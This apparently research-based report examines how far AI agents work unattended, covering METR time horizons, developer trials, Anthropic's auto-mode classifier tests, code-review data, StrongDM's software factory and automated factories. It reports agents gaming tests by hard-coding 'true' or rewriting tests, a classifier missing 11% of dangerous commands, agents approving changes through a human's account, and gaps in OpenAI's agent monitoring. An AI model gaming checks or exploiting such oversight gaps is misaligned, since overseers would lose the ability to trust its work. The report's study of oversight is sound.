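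Spending has the same limitation. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September, based on the prices it charges customers. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI attributed the rise partly to greater activity, but also to more expensive models and changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

The length of the tasks people request is also a poor measure of success. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that more than 70% of users asked Codex in May 2026 for at least one task that would take a person over an hour. This shows what users were willing to try, but some may have had to do the work themselves afterwards.

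### Time horizons at 50% and at 80%

METR tries to avoid the problem of changing requests by giving different AI models a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to each model's results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which its curve reaches those success rates.

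METR estimated that the length of the longest tasks leading models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 11 hours and 59 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the task length fell to 1 hour and 10 minutes. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same month, were 6 hours 30 minutes and 47 minutes. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so these figures understate what agents can do now.

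The two horizons are far apart because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A model fails once for every four successes at the 80% horizon and once for every success at the 50% horizon, so the ratio of failures to successes quadruples between them. METR's horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that each doubling of task length raises this ratio by only about half. Quadrupling it therefore takes a little over three doublings, from 70 minutes to about 12 hours.

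If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon is about 12 hours, that would be nearly four hours, but the measured 80% horizon is only 70 minutes. The model must therefore also fail at a fair number of short tasks for reasons other than their length, so giving it only short tasks would reduce the risk less than the 12-hour figure suggests.

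Unattended operation usually needs more than 80% reliability. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about five minutes at 95% success and about 20 seconds at 99%. The curve may not hold that far, and a firm can do much better on a narrow kind of task that it has tested thoroughly. Still, a model with even odds of finishing a 12-hour task may need checking on work that would take a person a few minutes.

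OpenAI's own results are also lower than the 50% horizon suggests. A model from February could complete half of the METR tasks that take humans around 12 hours, yet in October OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two- to four-hour tasks unaided. One reason is probably that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while a researcher's request may leave out much of what the researcher wants. OpenAI also doesn't count a task as unaided if someone stepped in, even if the agent could have finished it alone. Naam's comparison of projected and observed horizons also suggests a shortfall.

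### Days that hold more than 24 hours of work

Finished code is another measure of what engineers achieve with agents. Epoch AI studied the public repository of Codex, which its engineers at OpenAI can use as they build it. Epoch AI counted only the pull requests, or proposed sets of code changes, that had become part of Codex.

Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each package without AI tools. It took the median estimate, split the hours evenly over the days the contributor worked on the package, and added up each contributor's hours for each day. The analysis covers 41 core contributors from April 2025 to mid-June 2026.

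| Quarter | Days on which a contributor worked | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so the last column is a rough sign of how often AI let one person do more than a day allows. The change was more abrupt than the rise from 2% to 8% in a year suggests, because almost all of the increase came in 2026. The 2% represents only two days out of 101, and the share was at or below 1% in the second half of 2025.

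The estimates are an upper bound on the time that AI saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. An engineer might ask an agent for a testing tool that would take 30 hours to write by hand, but might have settled for a three-hour patch without the agent. The tool counts as 30 hours of work, but AI saved at most three hours, minus the time the engineer spent directing the agent. The tool may be more useful than the patch, but is unlikely to be ten times as useful.

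The AI judges' estimates are also uncertain. The judges largely agreed on which packages were bigger, but for the typical package the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If their middle estimate is twice too high, a day that appears to contain 24 hours of work contains only 12, which a determined engineer could do without AI. METR had found that similar AI estimates were within a factor of two to three of human ones. Epoch AI notes that this check doesn't apply directly to its own estimates, because METR's judges could read complete records of the agents' work.

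A consistent error in the judges' estimates wouldn't explain why the share of very productive days rose so much in 2026. Epoch AI's results are therefore fairly good evidence that AI began to increase these engineers' output substantially. They are much weaker evidence that agents worked unattended, since an engineer may have spent the whole day directing several agents and correcting their work. Even in the latest quarter, about three quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours of estimated work.

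### Developers who no longer want to work without AI

A controlled experiment can measure time saved more directly than estimates of what finished code would have cost. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had sped them up, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

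That result describes early 2025 and is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. Agents had become common by then, and many developers didn't want to do half their work without them. Some declined to take part, although METR (2026) acknowledges that it had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

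Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

This distorts the result because developers withhold the tasks AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the experiment measures a saving of only 10%.

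METR's raw estimates were an 18% reduction in time for the returning developers and a 4% reduction for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how much time they had spent on each task, which would be a problem even if everyone had agreed to take part.

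The developers' refusal shows how strongly they prefer working with AI, but it doesn't show that AI makes them faster, since people in the first trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down. METR's next study has the same weakness because it relied on people's estimates of their own gains. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much with AI, depending on the wording of the question.

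Gains in speed and gains in value differ because AI encourages people to do things they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data display. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the gain in speed is huge, but the display may add little value to the project.

Both answers are probably too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier mistake, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two measures of value. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value they produced.

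Respondents also put their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, around the time when METR's trial found that developers worked more slowly with AI. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the groups were different and value is not the same as speed. But they are a reason to be cautious about the survey's estimate of a doubling for March 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at results instead of impressions. Its central estimate is that the faster progress on well-defined tasks mentioned earlier was 1.9 times the historical rate. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR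 found most informative. Together, METR's studies make it likely that AI now speeds up skilled software work, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The studies also measure people working with AI, so even a large gain wouldn't show that AI could do the work without them.

### The share of code that AI writes

Companies and journalists often measure automation by the share of code that AI writes, but the result depends heavily on what they count. METR put the share of GitHub changes written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about 4% in early 2026. That figure covers only one product, and GitHub includes many hobby and old projects, so AI could still have written nearly all the code at some companies.

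AI's share of lines of code can also rise because AI writes longer programs. Suppose a team has ten tasks of equal value. Agents do five of them in 300 lines each, and people do the other five in 100 lines each. AI has written 75% of the code but done half the tasks. If a person later deletes half of the agents' lines as unnecessary, AI's share falls to 60%, although the agents did the same tasks.

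When code takes less effort to write, people also change what they choose to write. One argument in a discussion of a post on Anthropic's output by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, is that teams can now test more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. If so, the amount of code, and AI's share of it, would grow much faster than the number of useful products. Kwa's colleagues disagree about how to model this, but code grew far more than releases in the GitHub study mentioned earlier, which fits the argument.

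The share of code written by AI doesn't show who chose the task, corrected the agent or decided that the result was good enough. One agent may write a whole program while an engineer rejects four versions and explains what is wrong with each. Another may write the same program overnight from a single instruction. AI wrote 100% of the code in both cases, but only the second agent worked almost unattended.

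A better measure, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is how much of the company's AI research and development is led by AI. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where no AI is involved, to level 5, where AI does the work without people. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

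To apply the scale, Anthropic sampled work records from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks, which it grouped into 378 detailed categories. Its model Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the results for August 2026:

- AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.
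- AI led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.
- AI did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

People were still involved in every kind of work the third figure measured, so the first figure doesn't mean that Anthropic had automated nearly all its research. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but it calls for some caution because Anthropic's own model assigned the levels.

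Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% also measure different things. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research work, weighted by the human time it would take, while OpenAI's is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegated a third of their work and agents finished 46% of it without help, that would be only about 15% of the total.

Work led by AI may still need a human decision. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude would have led the work whether the engineer studied the repair for an hour or approved it without opening it.

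## How much people still check software agents, and what could replace the checks

Approval records don't show whether the engineer studied the agent's repair or never opened it. Better evidence of how closely people supervise agents is whether they switch approvals off, interrupt the agent or comment on its code. Anthropic has some of the most detailed data on this because it can see how customers use its products.

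### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from Claude Code and from the public API, the interface through which other companies build products on Claude. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but on the API they could see only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email. They analysed a random sample of 998,481 of these calls.

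When the study came out in February 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. Once users turn approvals off, they can no longer refuse a bad action in advance, so they have to interrupt.

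That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how closely people watched the other 91% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. And some interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to give missing context or corrections, while 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

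Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted. These questions give users a say without having to watch constantly, but only when the agent recognizes that it might be wrong.

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people are least involved in the tasks where an early mistake can affect the most later steps. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of almost a million.

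These figures cover one company's models, and almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Claude assigned the labels. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But it can't see what its customers do afterwards. A company might let an agent draft letters unattended and then have an employee read each one before sending it.

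### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that users give AI models less autonomy than the models could handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the longest turns have grown longer. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were gradually giving more freedom to systems that could already use it.

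Anthropic also cites data on its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is weaker evidence of an overhang, because people would intervene less with a better model even if they had already given the old one as much autonomy as it could handle.

The study contrasts these durations with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours. The two aren't directly comparable, as Anthropic warns, because an agent may finish such a task much faster than a person. And a firm that needs 95% reliability instead of 50% may already be giving its agents as much freedom as they can handle. Agents in early 2026 could probably have handled more autonomy than they were given, but nobody has measured this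 gap at the reliability firms need.

Newer data show longer runs with less human activity. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* covers Claude Code use at companies in spring 2026. By late April, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted around 90 minutes or more. In 83% of those turns, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Part of this difference comes from turn length alone, since two minutes of typing takes up most of a three-minute turn but very little of a 90-minute one. Long turns also don't always contain much work. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

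Anthropic's employees can no longer realistically read everything their agents write. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all that their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what the agents are doing, so they increasingly supervise summaries of the work.

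### What people catch when an agent asks permission

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on three of its subscription plans, replacing the setting it had studied in February, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, takes over the user's job of reviewing the agent's actions. The user can still watch the agent, interrupt it or switch back to manual approval.

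Anthropic's argument for the change starts with how rarely users refuse permission requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of them, and the rate had reached 97% by August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because a careful person would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a command they should refuse, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report. A research supplier recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the supplier recorded each tester's choice.

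| Who checked the command | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| The classifier | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either of them | 943 | 89.6% |

The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which accounts for the last row of the table. Adding a person to the classifier therefore made almost no difference. If people's misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

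The payments example assumed that a clerk catches 60% of errors. If the clerk caught only 13.6%, a $50 review of payments with a 2% error rate would pay for itself only when an error cost more than about $18,400, instead of $4,170. But the testers had less reason than the clerk to be careful, because they worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic, which designed the test, also sells the product that did well in it.

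Data from real use suggest the same. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. The share was 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

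The new default adds a check for some users. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with all permission requests bypassed, so no person or program reviewed individual actions in them. The classifier is still a weak safeguard for an agent with access to anything valuable, because it let through 11% of commands that the researchers had chosen as obviously dangerous.

People are much more critical of plans than of single commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Vonk's *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of those rejections must be requests for a different approach rather than discoveries of a danger. Even so, a plan describes choices the user understands and cares about, while a command may be one cryptic line among hundreds. Firms with limited human attention would probably get more from it by having people review plans rather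 than single commands.

### Lost skill and borrowed judgment

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automatic systems in industrial plants and aircraft are hard to supervise. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. Operators need more skill than usual to take over when something has gone wrong, but by then they have had less practice for months. Even a motivated person also can't keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators intervene least often.

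A developer supervising software has more time than an operator at a failing chemical plant, and can usually take an hour to study a change before releasing it, and run it again. The loss of skill is more worrying, since developers learned to judge code largely by writing it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, applies to AI agents a related idea from safety research, that new automation gives people different work, some of it entirely new, rather than just less work. Engineers already seem unsure of that new work. In a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported by Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

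People can also pay full attention and still not provide an independent check. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and make a policy recommendation. At four points, the analysts had to choose between two defensible methods. The agent made the best honest case for one of them, chosen by a coin flip the analysts didn't know about.

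The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences predicted 82% of the final recommendations, although its preference about the recommendation itself had no statistically clear effect. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

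A firm that counts an analyst's signature as a second opinion may only be getting the agent's opinion again, and the analyst may not be able to tell the firm that this has happened. The experiment doesn't show that experts accept bad advice. None of the analysts made a mistake by agreeing, since both options were reasonable and it can be sensible to follow a good argument.

### Who reviews the code

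Developers normally merge a pull request (add its changes to the program) only after someone else has reviewed it. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March.

Studies of how people review agents' pull requests mostly use older data from public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents. AI alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. Many projects review few requests of any kind, so a fairer comparison uses only projects that had both agent-written and human-written requests.

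| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |

In these projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human code.

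Human review of agents' code also became more common in another large sample. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written changes that developers merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the level for human-written changes, about 14%. But for 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% of human ones. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

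Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. In the five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares, developers merged 61% of human-written requests that no one else had approved, but only 12% of agent-written requests without such approval. When an unapproved human-written request was merged, the person who wrote it had usually merged it. Agents in those projects could not merge their own requests.

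How carefully people review matters as much as how often. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written requests during about seven months of 2025. They approved 30.1% of the requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

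Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. They can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would also lead careful reviewers to comment less and approve more. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds the same rise in approvals with experience, but it uses the same data, so it can't show which explanation is right. A much larger study, which *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites, suggests closer checking instead. Across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human code.

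Reviewers were still checking agents' code in early 2026, though some may have been reading it less closely. Agents' requests then grew sixfold in six months, and the number of reviewers surely did not, so it is unclear whether reviewers have kept up.

Records of human review are also becoming less reliable. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied the London start-up Bashi AI, where Manji is technical lead. Every change to the main program between October 3 and 16 had a valid approval from someone other than its author. But for 71 of the 263 changes (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agent, and neither Manji nor the platform recorded which were which. An auditor, or a researcher counting human reviews, could therefore mistake an agent for a person, though we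 can't tell from one small company how common this is.

### A factory whose code nobody reads

StrongDM's three-person AI team, which began work in July 2025, operates at level 5 of Shapiro's ladder, with no person writing or reviewing code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, explains how the team checks its software instead.

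StrongDM's team first relied on ordinary tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. But the agents took shortcuts to pass them. For example, if a test checks that a login function returns "true" for a valid user, an agent can pass it by writing a function that always returns "true", which lets anyone in. If the tests are stored with the code, an agent can also rewrite a test to match a faulty program. Pass-or-fail tests also suited much of StrongDM's software poorly because it contains AI whose answers vary from run to run.

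The team replaced the tests with a process that works roughly as follows:

1. People write a specification and a set of scenarios, each of which describes what a user wants to do from start to finish.
2. They often store the scenarios outside the codebase, so the agents that write the program can't tailor it to them.
3. Agents write the program.
4. Simulated users work through the scenarios in copies of the outside services that the program connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive.
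5. An AI model judges the runs. The score, which StrongDM calls "satisfaction", is the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user.
6. The agents revise the program and run the scenarios again until the results are good enough.

With its own copies of the services, StrongDM can run thousands of test scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous on a live system. The real services limit how many requests a customer can send, charge for them and may block an account for unusual activity. Willison explains that agents built the copies from the services' public documentation, aiming for full compatibility with the standard software developers use to connect to each service.

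Scenarios hidden from the agents are a real improvement on tests that the agents can edit. The protection weakens if the agents get detailed results over many rounds, because they can gradually fit the program to the scenarios without ever reading them. A program can also pass every scenario using a copy of Slack, then fail when customers use it with the real Slack, if the two differ.

The score also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 runs satisfy the user, for a score of 99%. The other 100 might all show a date in the wrong format, or they might all leave a dismissed employee with access to the company's files. The second failure would be a disaster for StrongDM, whose software manages such permissions. Somebody has to look at what the failures have in common, and somebody has to have thought of including a scenario with a dismissed employee.

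There is little independent evidence of how good the software is. Willison visited in October 2025 with a small group of invited guests and saw working demonstrations of the agents, the copies and the simulated users. StrongDM has since released a program of about 32,000 lines that anyone can inspect. The factory shows that software can work without anyone reading its code, but neither Willison nor McCarthy gives a failure rate, a security record or a comparison with code that people had reviewed.

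The method is also expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which would pay for 20 hours of human review at $50 an hour. Willison finds the method far less interesting at that price. But prices for a given level of AI performance have been falling so fast that this objection may not hold for long.

People at StrongDM still decide what the software should do, write scenarios and watch the results. They oversee the work before the agents start and after they finish, but they don't check the code. It is hard to tell how far this approach has spread. In *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026) presented four industry leaders with a future in which engineers maintain the system that builds software instead of the software itself. Two of them, in financial technology and telecommunications, said parts of industry already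 work this way. A third, in the car industry, doubted that engineers could ever write down everything they know.

Makers of safety-critical software are much more cautious. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior experts at four companies that build software into products such as machinery and energy controls. The experts found AI useful but consistently said it could not yet work in their field without an engineer in charge. Their products must behave the same way every time and leave a trail that an inspector can follow, and generated code makes both harder.

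### Machines that check machines

AI reviewers are the most common substitute for human ones. In the survey Kerner reports, sponsored by a seller of AI review tools, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Anthropic runs its own AI reviewer on nearly every pull request. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, try to confirm what they find and rank it by severity, but a person still decides whether to approve the pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the reviewer.

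Engineers at Anthropic marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong, InfoQ (2026) reports. That figure covers false alarms but not missed bugs. If a program has 100 bugs and the tool correctly reports 40 of them and nothing else, it has raised no false alarms but missed 60 bugs. To replace a human reviewer safely, a firm would need to know how many bugs the tool misses, which it can estimate by planting known bugs and counting how many the tool finds.

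A second AI reviewer adds less than it seems to if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Two reviewers that each miss 40% of bugs would together miss 16% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 40% if they missed exactly the same bugs. An agent that reviews its own code is probably closer to the second case, because it may repeat any misunderstanding it had when it wrote the code. Using a model from another company may help. Checking the program against something outside the code also helps. Both engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they checked the program this way, and StrongDM's hidden scenarios follow the same principle.

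Adding agents can reduce the amount of checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied agents on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less than an agent working alone and more often ignored problems or passed them on, much as people do when each assumes that someone else is responsible. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. A firm that replaces one reviewer with ten agents should therefore make one of them responsible for the result.

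Companies also use AI to monitor agents while they work, but in October 2026 METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

Mathematical proof avoids many of these weaknesses. A test shows that a program behaves correctly on the inputs someone tried, while a proof can cover every possible input. A simple, well-understood program called a proof checker verifies each step, so it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote the proof was careless or trying to cheat. Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for almost everyone. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

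In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, from October 2026, Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after finding and repairing bugs. One proof shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which no human reviewer could guarantee by reading the code.

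A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, under the stated conditions. In the payments example, a firm could have an agent prove that its program never pays the same invoice twice and never pays more than the invoice total. The program could satisfy both properties and still pay a fraudster who sent a convincing invoice. A person would have to notice that neither property restricts who gets paid. But reading two properties takes minutes, while reading the program might take weeks, so proofs could let a firm stop reading code and still understand what the code is allowed to do. Proofs are much less useful for work whose quality no one can define precisely, such as a clear report or a sensible product design.

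## How far factories and plants run without people

A gear is easier to check than a report or a product design because its drawing specifies every dimension and a machine can measure whether the part matches. Factories also have a head start, since machine tools were cutting metal in empty workshops decades before software teams had AI agents. But the most famous accounts of dark factories are old, and nearly all come from the company that owns the plant or sells its equipment.

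### FANUC and the month without people

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, is usually the first example given of a factory running without people. Manufacturing Dive, an American trade publication, repeats the standard account that a FANUC plant reportedly builds 50 robots per 24-hour shift and runs for a month without much human input. Those figures go back to at least 2003, when Gary Zywiol, a FANUC vice president, said the company turned off the heat and air conditioning as well as the lights.

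FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* mentions unmanned operation only for machining, where robots load the machine tools and work can continue through nights and weekends. In assembly, robots put together and test the amplifiers that drive FANUC's motors, but people assemble spindles and other heavy parts alongside collaborative robots, which are safe to stand next to.

FANUC's largest machining plant, which opened near Mount Tsukuba in September 2018, has 13 robot cells, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots. According to FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, a robot picks jumbled raw parts out of a bin with a magnet or a suction gripper. In the cells, cameras locate each part so that another robot can grip it and load it into the machine. After cutting, a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the rough edges. Automatic vehicles carry parts between the stages.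 FANUC describes everything "from input to output" as automated, but it also lists visual inspection and screw inspection as jobs it still finds difficult to automate.

Shinichi Tanzawa, then president of FANUC Europe, said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that only a handful of people work in some of the factories, and that most of the staff are engineers behind the scenes. They remain on call and manage by exception, stepping in when they get an automatic alarm on their phones.

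One FANUC assembly line may well have run for a month without people in 2003. The company now describes machining that runs unattended for a night or a weekend, with engineers on call and people doing part of the assembly and inspection.

### Getting through a weekend

Okuma, another Japanese machine-tool maker, built its DS3 plant to run without people for even longer. Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) gives the limit as 72 hours, enough to cover a weekend. The plant has robots and automated warehouses, and it also collects metal chips and cutting oil automatically.

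Chips and oil matter because an unattended machine stops as soon as something runs out, fills up or breaks. To run for 72 hours at 20 minutes per part, a machine needs 216 raw parts within a robot's reach and space for 216 finished ones. It also needs spare cutting tools and somewhere for the chips to go.

Faults are harder to plan for. If a cell like those at Tsukuba stopped at random, on average once every 100 hours, and then waited for a person, it would have about a 49% chance of running through a 72-hour weekend. Of 13 such cells, about six would still be running at the end. If each cell could clear nine out of ten faults by itself, its chance would rise to 93%, and about 12 of the 13 would still be running. FANUC's cells do something similar when a camera fails to find a part, repeating the step instead of stopping. FANUC calls preventing such minor stoppages the key to running the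 factory.

Even with self-clearing cells, the chance that all 13 run without a stop is about 39%. A firm that leaves its plant for the weekend therefore has to accept that some machines may stand idle until Monday. If the machines stop safely, the only harm is lost output. A software agent that stops halfway through a transfer of customer records may do much more harm.

American manufacturers are mostly extending unattended hours gradually. Manufacturing Dive reports that the United States has no fully automated plant. Daryl Edwards, a former plant manager quoted there, describes a client whose operators start the machine tools in the last hour or two of a shift and leave them running unattended overnight, which doesn't require AI. Tesla, which retreated from excessive automation in 2018, reports 90% automation at its Nevada plant, but that figure is a share of the work and doesn't show how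 long the plant could run without people.

### Razors and phones

Philips's razor plant in the Netherlands is the standard European example. Manufacturing Dive describes it as fully automated, with more than 120 robots and fewer than ten quality-assurance workers. Those figures have circulated since 2012, and the worker count leaves out everyone outside quality assurance. A New York Times reporter who visited that year found several dozen workers on each shift in the factory as a whole, about a tenth as many as at the company's plant in Zhuhai, China.

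Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing's Changping district has 11 automated lines and a rated capacity of 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds if it runs around the clock. The plant is known for making a phone every second, but at that rate it would make 10 million in about 2,800 hours, less than a third of the year. Both figures are capacities, so neither shows how many phones the plant has made. They also don't show how many technicians keep the lines running, which matters more for oversight.

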